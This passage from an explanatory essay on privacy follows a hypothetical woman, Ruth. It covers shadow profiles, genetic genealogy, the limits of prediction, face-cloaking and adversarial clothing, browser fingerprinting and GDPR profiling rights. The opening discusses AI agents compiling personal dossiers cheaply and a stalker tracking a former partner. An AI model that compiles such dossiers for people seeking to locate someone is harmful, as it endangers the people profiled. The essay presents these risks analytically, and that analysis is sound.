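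The estimate assumes that the townspeople are like the volunteers. Many, particularly young children and some very old people, would have left fewer traces online, so the agent would produce thinner dossiers on them. The observer would also need a list of residents with enough detail to distinguish people who share a name. An electoral roll would cover most adults, and a town council or tax office already has a better list.

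Reading the dossiers would be harder than compiling them. A 12,800-word dossier takes nearly an hour to read, so reading the whole town's would take about 44 people a year, not counting the time needed to check the claims. In practice, software would sort the dossiers and officials would read only those it selected. A resident might then lose a permit or a job interview because of a mistake in their dossier, without anyone having looked at the evidence.

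A man looking for a former partner who is hiding from him needs only one dossier, so the cost of profiling a whole town is irrelevant. Even before AI agents, he could perhaps have afforded $284 for a detective. But a detective knows that a request to find a woman who left no forwarding address may come from the man she fled, and can turn away a client who seems dangerous. An AI assistant could also refuse. Of the volunteers who had read their own dossiers, 42% thought that assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help, according to 爱范儿. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, he wouldn't need a company's permission, but he would still have to build an agent that searches as well as the one in the study, which Paleka and colleagues have not released.

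## What other people's data reveal about someone who abstains

Suppose Ruth goes further and closes all her online accounts. Her friends, her sister and her cousins keep theirs, and thousands of women much like her continue to answer surveys and use loyalty cards. An observer can still learn about her from what people say about her, what her friends are like, and general rules about people who share her age or occupation.

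### What friends and relatives mention

When one of Ruth's friends lets an app read the contacts on their phone, the app can upload her name, number and email address. If 30 friends do this, the company knows of 30 people who know her. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) quotes a line that was once in Facebook's terms: "We receive information about you from your friends and others". It also describes how a bug that came to light in 2013 revealed that Facebook had been collecting its users' phone numbers and email addresses from other people's contact lists. Facebook officials denied that this breached privacy, arguing that members had shared the lists voluntarily.

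Members' contact lists also reveal ties between people who never joined a social network. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) combined members' friendships with their email contacts outside the network. Software could then infer a substantial proportion of the relationships between non-members.

Posts by relatives can reveal even more. If Ruth's sister wishes her a happy 34th birthday on the right day, she has published Ruth's full date of birth, which provides about half of the 28 bits needed to pick out one American. A tagged photo links Ruth's name to her face. An observer can also work out a family tie that nobody has mentioned, as Paleka and colleagues' agent did with the colonel's child. Ruth can ask her family to be discreet, as Janet Vertesi did during her pregnancy, but this works only if they all remember. She could also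 give different email addresses to different groups of friends, which would make it harder for a company to tell that the entries refer to one person.

### Guessing from the people she knows

People tend to have friends who resemble them, so a company that knows Ruth's friends can guess things about her that none of them has said. A shadow profile is a file of such guesses about someone who withheld the facts or has no account.

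Sarigol and colleagues tested how accurate shadow profiles could be, using 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. Account numbers showed the order in which people had joined, so the researchers could treat the first 60%, for example, as members and everyone who joined later as outsiders. They assumed that between 50% and 90% of members had shared their contacts. They used the members' data to train software to predict a person's sex and sexual orientation from the traits of their friends and friends' friends. They then applied the software to the outsiders and checked its predictions against the profiles these people later created.

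Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, found that guesses about outsiders' sexual orientation improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and that these two effects multiply each other. But the guesses were not very accurate. In one setting, the software guessed correctly for 52% of outsiders who had at least one friend in the network. Nearly half of the people with a known orientation were heterosexual men, so guessing "heterosexual man" every time would have been almost as accurate. The software did better than chance on gay men, particularly those with many gay friends, but it recognised only 9% of gay men when about a tenth of their known friends were gay men.

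A real company might do better, because it would have far more data than the few public facts the researchers used. But every outsider in the test eventually joined Friendster, and someone who refuses to join any network may have less typical friends. In the Science News article *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia said the results show that platforms could build such profiles, not that they do.

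A better-known study, *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017), seems to suggest that Ruth's friends reveal almost everything about her. It used the posts of 927 Twitter users, and of the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most, to calculate how often an ideal program could predict the next word a user would write. After reading a typical user's earlier posts, the program would still face about 6.6 bits of uncertainty, as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. It could be right at most about 53% of the time.

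The posts of eight or nine contacts allowed predictions as accurate as those made from the user's own posts. Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated to all of a user's contacts and estimated that accuracy could reach at most 61%, compared with 64% if the program also had the user's own posts. A platform might therefore keep 95% of the achievable accuracy (61/64) after someone deletes their account.

Much of the 95% has nothing to do with friendship. When random users replaced the contacts, the limit was still about 51%, since everyone uses common phrases and discusses the same news. Using friends' posts instead raised it by ten points, and adding the user's own posts raised it by another three. This still supports the structural view, because the friends' posts contributed more than the user's own. But these figures are upper limits on how accurately a user's words can be predicted, and nobody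 used them to predict a user's politics or health.

The researchers also used each user's mentions to identify that user's closest contacts. If Ruth has never had an account, an observer has to find her friends some other way and won't have their public conversations with her. Bagrow and colleagues add that friends' posts become less informative about someone who has left, because the friends change.

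### Rules learned from volunteers

An observer who knows none of Ruth's friends can use data about strangers instead. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe how a company can learn from a few willing people that an easily observed trait tends to go with a hidden one, then infer the hidden trait in everyone who has the observable one. They call this the tyranny of the minority, "a choice forced upon the majority by a consenting minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which learned the signs of pregnancy from the purchases of customers who had signed up for its baby registry, and used them to estimate how likely other shoppers were to be pregnant.

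Suppose 10,000 people in a city tell a sleep-tracking app whether they sleep badly. Ruth, a nurse in the same city, has never used the app. An insurer buys the answers and finds Ruth's age, district and occupation on a hospital website.

| What the insurer knows about Ruth | Volunteers who match | Share who sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 20% |
| In her thirties, and her district | 400 | 25% |
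| The same, and that she is a nurse | 40 | 60% |

The insurer concludes that Ruth probably sleeps badly. If the rule holds for people outside the app, this guess will be right for 60 in every 100 nurses like her. But the rule is shaky, because it was learned from only 40 nurses and people who sleep badly are more likely to install a sleep app. The sample is so small that the true share could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Ruth disclosed nothing about her sleep, but the insurer could still make the guess because it knew her job. If she had withheld that too, it would have put her chance of sleeping badly at 25%, barely above average.

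In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict how particular Americans would answer questions in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. A prediction scored 1 if it matched the person's answer and 0 if it was as far off as possible.

Random answers scored 0.629 on average. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and one given 14 demographic facts, including age, income and party, scored 0.746. Adding the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions raised the score only to 0.748. Most of the improvement over random answers therefore came from general patterns in how people answer. The person's earlier answers helped more with predicting who would score higher than others. They raised the correlation between predicted and real answers from 0.145 to 0.197, which is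 still weak, since 1 is a perfect match.

A person's own answers helped more in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). Models given hundreds of someone's answers to a German household survey predicted their other answers with a correlation of up to 0.59. Much of the difference is probably because these questions came from the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies. A company that has surveyed its customers for years may therefore predict their answers on familiar subjects fairly well, but Ruth can deny it that advantage by not answering its surveys.

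Demographic rules also make people look more alike than they are. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries from their survey profiles. All six correctly predicted that richer people would be more satisfied on average, but within each income group their predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's real answers. Some narrowing is sensible because a careful forecaster avoids extreme guesses, but a company that took the predictions literally would overlook many poor people who are satisfied and many rich people who are not. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) likewise advises researchers to trust such models most for group totals and least for individuals.

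### Relatives' DNA

Genetics is the clearest case of exposure through other people, because relatives share DNA even if they have never met. A consumer ancestry test reads hundreds of thousands of points in a customer's genome. The customer can upload the results to a site such as GEDmatch, which looks for long stretches of DNA that two people inherited from the same ancestor. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy* explains that these stretches break up a little more with every generation. First cousins share about 12.5% of their DNA on average, and third cousins, who have a pair of great-great-grandparents in common, share about 0.8%.

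Police who find unidentified DNA at a crime scene can search a DNA genealogy site for the person's cousins, build a family tree from public records, and look for a relative of the right age and sex who lived nearby. They then compare that relative's DNA with the crime scene sample. According to *Developments in forensic DNA analysis*, the method became widely known in 2018, when police in California arrested Joseph DeAngelo as the suspected Golden State Killer.

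Erlich and colleagues estimated the same year that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. They also calculated that a database covering only 2% of a population would contain a third cousin of almost everyone in that population. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes how they demonstrated the method by identifying an anonymous woman in a research dataset through her relatives on GEDmatch.

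Matching someone's DNA to a third cousin does not by itself identify them. *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit* estimates that investigators may have to consider more than 150 people and spend over 100 hours on the search. But Erlich and colleagues calculated that knowing the person's sex, their age to within five years and where they lived to within 100 miles would reduce a list of about 850 possible relatives to 16 or 17. Much of the remaining work is searching public records, which AI agents already do cheaply.

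Police were routinely using genetic genealogy in 2026. Dhandapani and Boyette (2026), in *‘A miracle’: Teen murdered nearly 26 years ago identified through genetic genealogy*, describe how it was used to identify Tiffany Bradley, whom investigators had known only as "Chelsea Jane Doe". Rules still differ from place to place. In November, according to *New York weighs a DNA option that could give cold-case investigators new leads* (2026), a New York state commission was still considering whether State Police laboratories could use a more detailed form of DNA analysis.

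Access also depends on the companies that hold the data. In 2019 GEDmatch restricted police searches for suspects to users who had agreed to them, while Ancestry and 23andMe have said they resist police requests unless the law compels them to comply. Investigators don't always follow such policies. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the FBI had used consumer DNA data that were supposed to be off limits to identify Bryan Kohberger, the Idaho murderer whose phone had dropped off the network.

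The US government's DNA database is also growing quickly. *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* (Kimery, 2026) reports a Georgetown estimate that immigration authorities added nearly 920,000 profiles in 2025. These profiles record far fewer genetic markers than an ancestry test, so they can reveal a parent or a brother but not a third cousin.

Ruth can't prevent this by refusing to take a test, and she can't ask cousins she has never heard of to refuse one. But an observer needs a sample of her DNA, such as a hair or saliva on a coffee cup, and the method can then identify her as its source. A former partner who already knows her name couldn't use it to find out where she lives now.

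A relative's DNA can also reveal something about Ruth, even when nobody has a sample of hers. If her mother posts online about carrying the gene variant that causes Huntington's disease, any reader can work out that Ruth had a one in two chance of inheriting it. Few traits are so simple, because most depend on many genes and on the life a person leads.

### Why lives are hard to predict

The best-known attempt to predict how people's lives turn out was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues described in 2020. They gave 160 research teams detailed records on more than 4,200 American families, from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average for everyone. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best scores were 0.23 for whether the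 household suffered material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent was laid off. The winning models were only slightly better than a formula with four variables.

One possible explanation for the contest's poor predictions was that it had chosen unusually difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* by using the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training thousands of models for each. The median score was 0.03. For the typical outcome, the elaborate models scored 0.01 higher than a formula with a single variable.

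The few outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues could predict well tended to be stable. Height scored 0.62, but the child's sex and height at age nine were enough to reach that score. Household income scored 0.53. An observer with old records can thus guess fairly well whether a family is still poor, but can hardly guess whether a child will be suspended from school. The researchers did not test the newest kinds of model, and predictions over a few months might be more accurate than these six-year ones.

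Larger datasets and newer models have not solved the problem. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults under 46 would have a child within three years. Some could use official records of the whole population's family, income, work and housing. The best model based on these records identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of those it predicted would have one did not. A language model and another system designed to analyze life histories did no better than older methods.

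The best model based on a survey of far fewer people also found about two-thirds of those who had a child, but only 9% of the people it picked did not have one. Births were more common in the survey group, which accounts for part of the gap. Even so, when Sivak and colleagues compared the two models on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors. Its main advantage was that the survey had asked people whether and when they wanted children. A formula based on their answers alone beat most of the models the researchers submitted. This is good news for Ruth because she can keep her plans to herself, even though the government has her tax records whatever she does.

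In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given a person's history up to some point, the model correctly predicted the next major event, such as a marriage or a change of job, 61.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for a simple statistical model. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as any other model tested. Some of these events are easy to predict. For example, after people start military service, their next event is almost always finishing it. To use the model, an observer would also first have to obtain the person's own history.

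### Finding a person and predicting her life

Machines are much better at identifying people than at predicting their lives, and more computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. When software looks for the person behind an account or a DNA sample, the right answer already exists, and each new fact rules out more candidates until one is left. Whether Ruth will have a child or lose her job depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which they knew everyone's age, relationship and wish for a child exactly, but chance in conception and pregnancy still made perfect prediction impossible.

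The facts that identify Ruth may be of little use for predicting her behaviour. A rule has to come from people who resemble her, and each distinctive fact reduces their number. The insurer had 40 nurses to learn from. If it added Ruth's exact date of birth, it could probably pick her out of the whole city, but it would have no volunteers left to compare her with.

Guesses about what is already true of her, such as her politics or health, lie somewhere in between. They can be accurate if she has left strong clues or if her friends are very alike, but poor if the observer knows only her age and district.

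Companies can still profit from poor predictions. An insurer with a million customers gains from a rule that is right slightly more often than chance, even if the rule is wrong about hundreds of thousands of them. If the insurer wrongly decides that Ruth sleeps badly, she may pay more because of what 40 strangers told an app. She can correct the mistake only by telling the insurer how she sleeps.

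## Tools that try to mislead recognition systems

Ruth can't stop strangers from answering surveys, but she can interfere with the data she produces herself. Programmers, artists and researchers have made many tools for this.

| What the tool does | Examples | What the observer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds data | Tracker blockers, Tor | Less data |
| Distorts data | Fawkes and LowKey (for photos), patterned clothing, infrared glasses, CV Dazzle make-up | The true data in altered form |
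| Buries data in noise | TrackMeNot, AdNauseam | The true data mixed with fakes |

A tracker blocker stops a browser from loading code that follows people across websites. Tor, the browser Janet Vertesi used, passes traffic through several other computers to hide where it came from. TrackMeNot sends fake queries to search engines, and AdNauseam clicks on every advertisement it finds.

### How a cloak moves a face

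An image cloak is a faint pattern that software adds to a photo. Friends still see the same person, but a recognition system computes the wrong list of numbers for the face. Suppose the list has only two numbers, and Ruth's ordinary photos give about (2, 5). She posts a cloaked photo that gives (7, 2), and a company copies it into its gallery under her name. Later, a shop camera films her without the cloak, and her face gives (2, 5). Her gallery entry is 5.8 units away, but a stranger's entry at (3, 4) is only 1.4 units away, so the software identifies her as the stranger.

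Fawkes, which computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in 2020, and LowKey, which followed in 2021, both try to spoil the gallery in this way. Other cloaks alter the photo that the observer wants to identify, for cases where the gallery already holds an ordinary picture. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, describe a recent one called FaceCloak:

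1. From one real photo, an image generator makes eight artificial pictures of the user with different expressions, poses and lighting.
2. Software finds the face in a reference gallery whose numbers are most like the user's, and the face whose numbers are least like them.
3. It calculates how changing each pixel would move the user's numbers towards the distant face and away from the similar one, and changes each pixel slightly.
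4. After ten rounds, it saves the pattern, which the user can add to any photo of themselves.

The cloak changes most colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, though it may change some by 32, mainly around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely detailed areas. A face picture 112 pixels square has more than 37,000 colour values, so many small changes can add up to a large shift in the result. The designers can't practise on an observer's private software, so they use publicly available recognisers and hope the cloak will also work on others.

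### The argument against cloaking photos

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that cloaks like Fawkes and LowKey can't protect people in the long run, however well designed they are.

1. The user has to commit first. Once a company has copied a cloaked photo from the web, the user can't improve the cloak on that copy.
2. The company chooses its software afterwards. It can run the public cloaking tool on other people's photos and train a recogniser on the results, or simply wait for better recognisers.
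3. Faces change slowly. A photo of someone at 20 can still help to recognise them at 30, so a company that defeats an old cloak can keep using the old photos and ignore the newer ones.
4. Many people already have uncloaked photos online. A company can build its gallery entirely from pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

If these premises hold, a cloak has to defeat every recogniser anyone builds before the user's face changes much. Better cloaks can't restore protection to photos that a company already holds.

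Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the second premise on about 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked all the person's gallery photos, then searched for that person with uncloaked ones. A standard recogniser was wrong 8% of the time for unprotected people and 55% to 77% for those with cloaked photos. After the researchers trained it on cloaked photos, it made no more mistakes with protected people than with anyone else.

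Operators of recognition systems could also defeat these tools by waiting for newer recognisers. The original Fawkes failed against every recogniser except the one it had targeted. An updated version from April 2021 completely defeated its new target but failed against MagFace, a recogniser published the month before. LowKey defeated MagFace, but not a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. When someone had cloaked half their photos with the old Fawkes and half with the new one, the recogniser that the new version targeted was wrong only 6% of the time, so the update didn't help them.

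The celebrities' photos were clearer and better labelled than most of what a company would collect. But the researchers counted a cloak as successful whenever the system's first match was wrong, even though police can look through a list of 50 matches. The experiments don't show how long any particular cloak will last. A cloak that lasted six months might help someone who had to stay hidden for that long, but she couldn't check whether it was still working, and keeping the photo offline would be safer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that cloaks will persuade cautious people to post photos they would otherwise keep private.

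Members of the Fawkes team accept much of this. In *SoK*, a survey of such tools, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) found none that gave lasting protection against systems that keep changing. They add that the tools generally assume an observer who collects faces in bulk, rather than someone, such as a former partner, who is looking for one woman. Some designers have proposed group cloaking, in which many users alter their photos so that false matches crowd out the real one. This could help people who have old photos online, but it wouldn't work against a company that uses only pictures from before the tools existed.

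### Newer cloaks against a persistent observer

FaceCloak seems much stronger in tests. Yahn and colleagues found that, across two collections of photos, it kept the right person from being the software's first choice 81% to 88% of the time on average, and out of the top five choices 75% to 83% of the time. But the tests used fixed recognition systems, several of them designed before 2020, and none had been trained on cloaked photos.

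Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, tested cloaks against a tracker that searches repeatedly. It starts with one photo of the target, searches a collection of pictures, adds every match to its gallery, and searches again until it finds nothing new. In a preliminary test with one celebrity, this method raised the tracker's success from about 39% to 99% against Fawkes and from 9% to 99% against LowKey. Against newer cloaks that imitate make-up, it found more than 80% of the target's photos in almost every test.

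Fan and colleagues think the cloaks fail because each tool alters every photo in a similar way, so one recognised photo helps the tracker find the rest. They built a cloak that varies its changes from photo to photo, which reduced the tracker's success to 22–37% on three collections and 43–52% on a fourth. Even so, if Ruth posts 20 photos under a pseudonym and the tracker finds only six of them, those six may be enough to link the account to her.

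An observer can also try to remove the cloak from a photo. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, can remove a noise-like cloak too, according to *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025). *DUNE* (2026) reports that cloaks that look like make-up tend to survive this better, because the model treats the changes as part of the face. Making a photo smaller may also be enough to defeat a cloak. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) found that this defeated most protective patterns, although it tested patterns meant to stop software from editing or animating faces, not from recognising them.

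### Patterns on faces and clothes

A pattern worn in front of a camera reverses the order in which the two sides act, because the shop has already installed its software when Ruth decides what to wear. She can also wear something else next week. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore say the wearer has the advantage, and they exclude worn disguises from their argument. But the wearer rarely knows what software the shop uses. If the shop keeps the video, it can also run a better recogniser on it next year, when she can't change what she wore.

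In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, which used bold make-up and hair across the face to break up the light and dark areas that face detectors of the time relied on. Harvey has since warned that these designs don't work against detectors based on neural networks. In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University printed patterned spectacle frames that made a system mistake one of them, a man, for the actor Milla Jovovich in 88% of photos. The researchers knew exactly how that system worked, which most people trying to avoid recognition would not.

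In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed stripes and chevrons to mislead many recognisers at once. When an image generator applied the best pattern to photos, average accuracy across ten recognisers fell to 26.2%. They then painted three patterns on the faces of 20 volunteers, spending five to ten minutes on each, and photographed them. The 1,120 photos included some of bare faces.

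| Pattern painted on the face | Average accuracy | Lowest of the ten recognisers | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Random | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Best stripes from a limited set of colours | 82.8% | 62.1% | 96.8% |
| Best chevrons in any colours | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |

The designed patterns clearly misled the recognisers more than random paint did, but far less than the generated pictures had suggested. All three recognisers that used transformers, a newer type of neural network, stayed above 90%. The good lighting made recognition easier than it would be on many streets, and the test compared pairs of photos rather than searching a large gallery. Several volunteers couldn't unlock their phones while painted, probably because phones require a very close match. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and hide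 it better.

Infrared glasses hide part of the wearer's face from cameras with glare that people can't see. Some shine infrared light at the camera, while others reflect the infrared light that many security cameras emit at night. They do little against a camera that filters out infrared, as most do by day.

Patterned clothes usually target the detector, which has to find Ruth in the picture before other software can analyse her face or walk. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed two men turning round in them. The table gives the share of video frames in which a detector missed the men. The hardened detector had been trained on deliberately altered pictures.

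| Clothes designed to fool | Missed by the ordinary detector | Missed by the hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary detector | 96% | 5% |
| The hardened detector | 68% | 77% |
| Both of these and a third | 96% | 65% |

The clothes in the last row also fooled eight other defences in at least 69% of frames. Updating a detector can therefore make one outfit nearly useless, but a designer who can test against the update may find a new pattern that works.

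In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) made clothes that look like ordinary camouflage to people. In real-world tests, a detector missed the wearer more than 90% of the time from most angles. In simulations, the miss rate fell from 96% at 3 metres to 61% at 9 metres. A pattern designed against one detector also worked against some others, but its success rate ranged from 63% to 97% on the three the researchers highlight.

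Both sets of clothes hide a person less completely than these percentages suggest. If a camera records 25 frames a second and the software misses Ruth in 90% of them, it still detects her two or three times a second. One sharp frame of her face may be enough for a recogniser. The patterns also don't hide her from a guard watching the screen, and might help the guard find her again.

### Browser fingerprints and the crowd problem

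Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained another program to detect photos cloaked with Fawkes and LowKey. It found 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. They warn that police might take an interest in anyone who uses such a tool. Barocas and Levy's point about standing out can be quantified here, because detecting a tool that one person in 1,000 uses reveals about 10 bits of identifying information about each user.

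Browser fingerprinting can identify a returning visitor without a cookie, the small file that websites usually store for this purpose. A website's code collects details such as the browser's version, screen size, time zone and fonts. It may also have the browser draw a hidden picture, which comes out slightly differently on different machines. Together, these details form the fingerprint. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) explains that fingerprinting is hard to detect or prevent because it stores nothing on the visitor's device. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a study that found fingerprinting on more than a quarter of the 10,000 most popular websites, and describes such automated counts as too low.

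In a 2010 EFF experiment, 84% of about 470,000 browsers had a fingerprint that no other browser in the sample shared. The visitors had come to a site about privacy, so they may have had unusual settings. A French study in 2018 found that only about a third of two million fingerprints collected on an ordinary website were unique. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, concludes that such figures depend on sample size and may not apply to other groups.

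According to the same survey, 80% of fingerprints change within ten days, but people can often still be recognized because most of the details usually stay the same. EFF wrote a simple program to match changed fingerprints with old ones. It proposed a match for about two-thirds of them, and 99% of those matches were right.

Suppose a forum has 100,000 visitors and Ruth is the only one with her combination of fonts and screen size. The forum can recognise her browser on every visit. To hide, she could install an add-on that identifies her laptop as an iPhone. But if its graphics chip and fonts still look like a laptop's, the forum can detect the mismatch and use it to recognise her, because hardly anyone else will have the same one. A research tool called FP-Scanner checks for such mismatches. *Browser Fingerprinting Using WebAssembly* (Guri and Fibert, 2025) describes a method that times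 how a browser performs calculations and memory tasks, which is harder to fake than the name of a device.

The Tor browser takes the opposite approach and tries to make all its users look the same. If Ruth is one of 200 visitors to the forum who use it, the forum can use her fingerprint to narrow her down to those 200, but not much further. If she is the only visitor who uses Tor, the forum can recognise her as easily as before, though it still can't see her internet address.

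In December 2013, a Harvard student named Eldo Kim emailed bomb threats to get out of an exam. He used Tor, which hid where the emails came from, but he connected through Harvard's own Wi-Fi, and the university could see who had used Tor on its network in the hours before. FBI agents questioned Kim, who confessed. Tor had worked as designed, but too few people at Harvard were using it at the time to hide him among them.

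More elaborate protection doesn't help individual users blend in, because each unusual setting reduces the number of people whose browsers look like theirs. Browser makers can solve this problem by giving everyone the same protection automatically. Since 2018, for example, Apple's Safari has given websites less information about each device's settings and fonts, so its users are protected without having to choose settings that make them stand out.

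### Noise and observers who cross-check

TrackMeNot and AdNauseam try to surround one person's real behaviour with fakes, so they don't depend on a crowd in the same way. Brunton and Nissenbaum, who defend such tools, compare them to an orb-weaving spider that fills its web with decoys of itself. The decoys are poor copies, but when a wasp attacks they give the spider a second or two to escape. Obfuscation can likewise be worthwhile without deceiving an observer for ever, if it covers one action, makes a file less valuable or forces the observer to spend more. Even when it does none of these, Brunton and Nissenbaum see some value in the "mere gesture" of refusal.

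This modest claim is easiest to defend when the observer has one source of information and has to act quickly. If a friend carries Ruth's phone around another part of town, someone who sees only the phone's location will look for her in the wrong place, which may be all she needs for an afternoon. But an observer who also has her bank records or a camera recording from the clinic can see that she and her phone were in different places. The false trail then reveals that she was trying to hide something. Paleka and colleagues' agent inferred the same from planted clues.

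Fake searches also leave the real ones in the log. In 2010, the computer scientists Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena showed that ordinary machine learning programs, given a short history of a person's searches, could separate many of the real queries from TrackMeNot's fake ones. Real searches are often related to each other. Ruth might look up a clinic, then its opening hours, then the bus that goes there, and a fake query about football won't hide the connection. If her name or street appears in several searches, adding fake ones won't remove it.

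The argument that such tools raise costs is stronger for AdNauseam, because advertisers often pay for each click. Google removed it from the Chrome extension store in 2017. In a test that Nissenbaum and her collaborator Daniel Howe described to MIT Technology Review in 2021, Google's system charged for at least some of AdNauseam's automatic clicks. This suggests that the clicks can get past Google's filters, but it doesn't show that they stop Google from learning a user's interests. A company could still compare the clicks with purchases, which AdNauseam doesn't fake.

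### Which tools survive better software

The tools that stay effective longest keep information from the observer. If a tracker blocker stops a company from receiving a record of a page visit, the company can't recover it later with a better model, though it may learn of the visit from the website itself. Tor similarly withholds the user's internet address. Both tools need updates because tracking companies find new ways around them, but the updates don't have to protect data that earlier versions already withheld.

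A cloak can't guarantee lasting protection, because it is meant to leave the face recognisable to friends. The photo still contains the information needed to identify the person, and a recogniser that comes closer to human sight will be better able to use it. Cropping the face out or covering it with a solid block removes it from the picture, so later software can't recover it. Blurring is less reliable because some of the face's pattern remains, and in 2016 researchers trained neural networks to recognise people in blurred and pixelated photos.

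Wearable patterns and noise are most useful when the danger passes quickly. They may prevent an automatic alarm at a demonstration, or mislead someone who is looking for Ruth that afternoon. If the observer keeps the recording or the log, someone could later examine it with better software while the information can still hurt her. A woman hiding from a former partner may face that risk for years, so she would do better to keep her face out of photos.

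## Legal rights to refuse profiling

A legal right to refuse profiling could spare people from having to evade ever better software, because an organisation that obeys the law has to stop profiling them when they refuse. What people can refuse depends on where they live and who is profiling them. The European Union gives people a general set of rights over data about them. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so Americans rely on state laws, such as California's, and on constitutional limits on the police.

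### Profiling under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, finances, work performance, interests or movements. An insurer is profiling a customer if its software infers from her data that she sleeps badly.

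Recital 26 of the GDPR's preamble sets out when a person counts as identifiable. The test covers every means that the organisation or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify a person, including singling them out, given the cost, the time and the available technology. AI agents affect the result because they can identify people cheaply. Li used them to match nameless interviews to the interviewees' publications for less than 50 cents an attempt. A company can hardly argue that nobody is likely to try at that price, so cheaper identification should bring more data under the GDPR.

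Article 21 gives Ruth a right to object to profiling. If an organisation profiles her for direct marketing, it must stop when she objects. For other purposes, she must give reasons based on her own situation, and the organisation can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. This weaker right applies only when the organisation relies on its own "legitimate interests" or on a public task. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw that instead. If it needs the data to carry out a contract with her, or the law requires it to keep the data, she can't object.

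Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but a 2025 Act relaxed these limits for decisions that don't use sensitive data.

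### Court rulings on scores and guesses

Article 22 can apply to a company that scores people even when another company makes the final decision. A German bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

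A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

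Inferences about sensitive matters get more protection. Article 9 forbids organisations from processing data that reveal matters such as health, politics, religion or sexual orientation, unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. In *OT* (2022), the court considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the court treated publishing it as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct.

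On this reasoning, the inference that Ruth has insomnia is probably health data, even if she sleeps soundly. However, the rulings don't settle how strong an inference must be to count, and if every weak statistical link with health were enough, most shopping lists would be health data.

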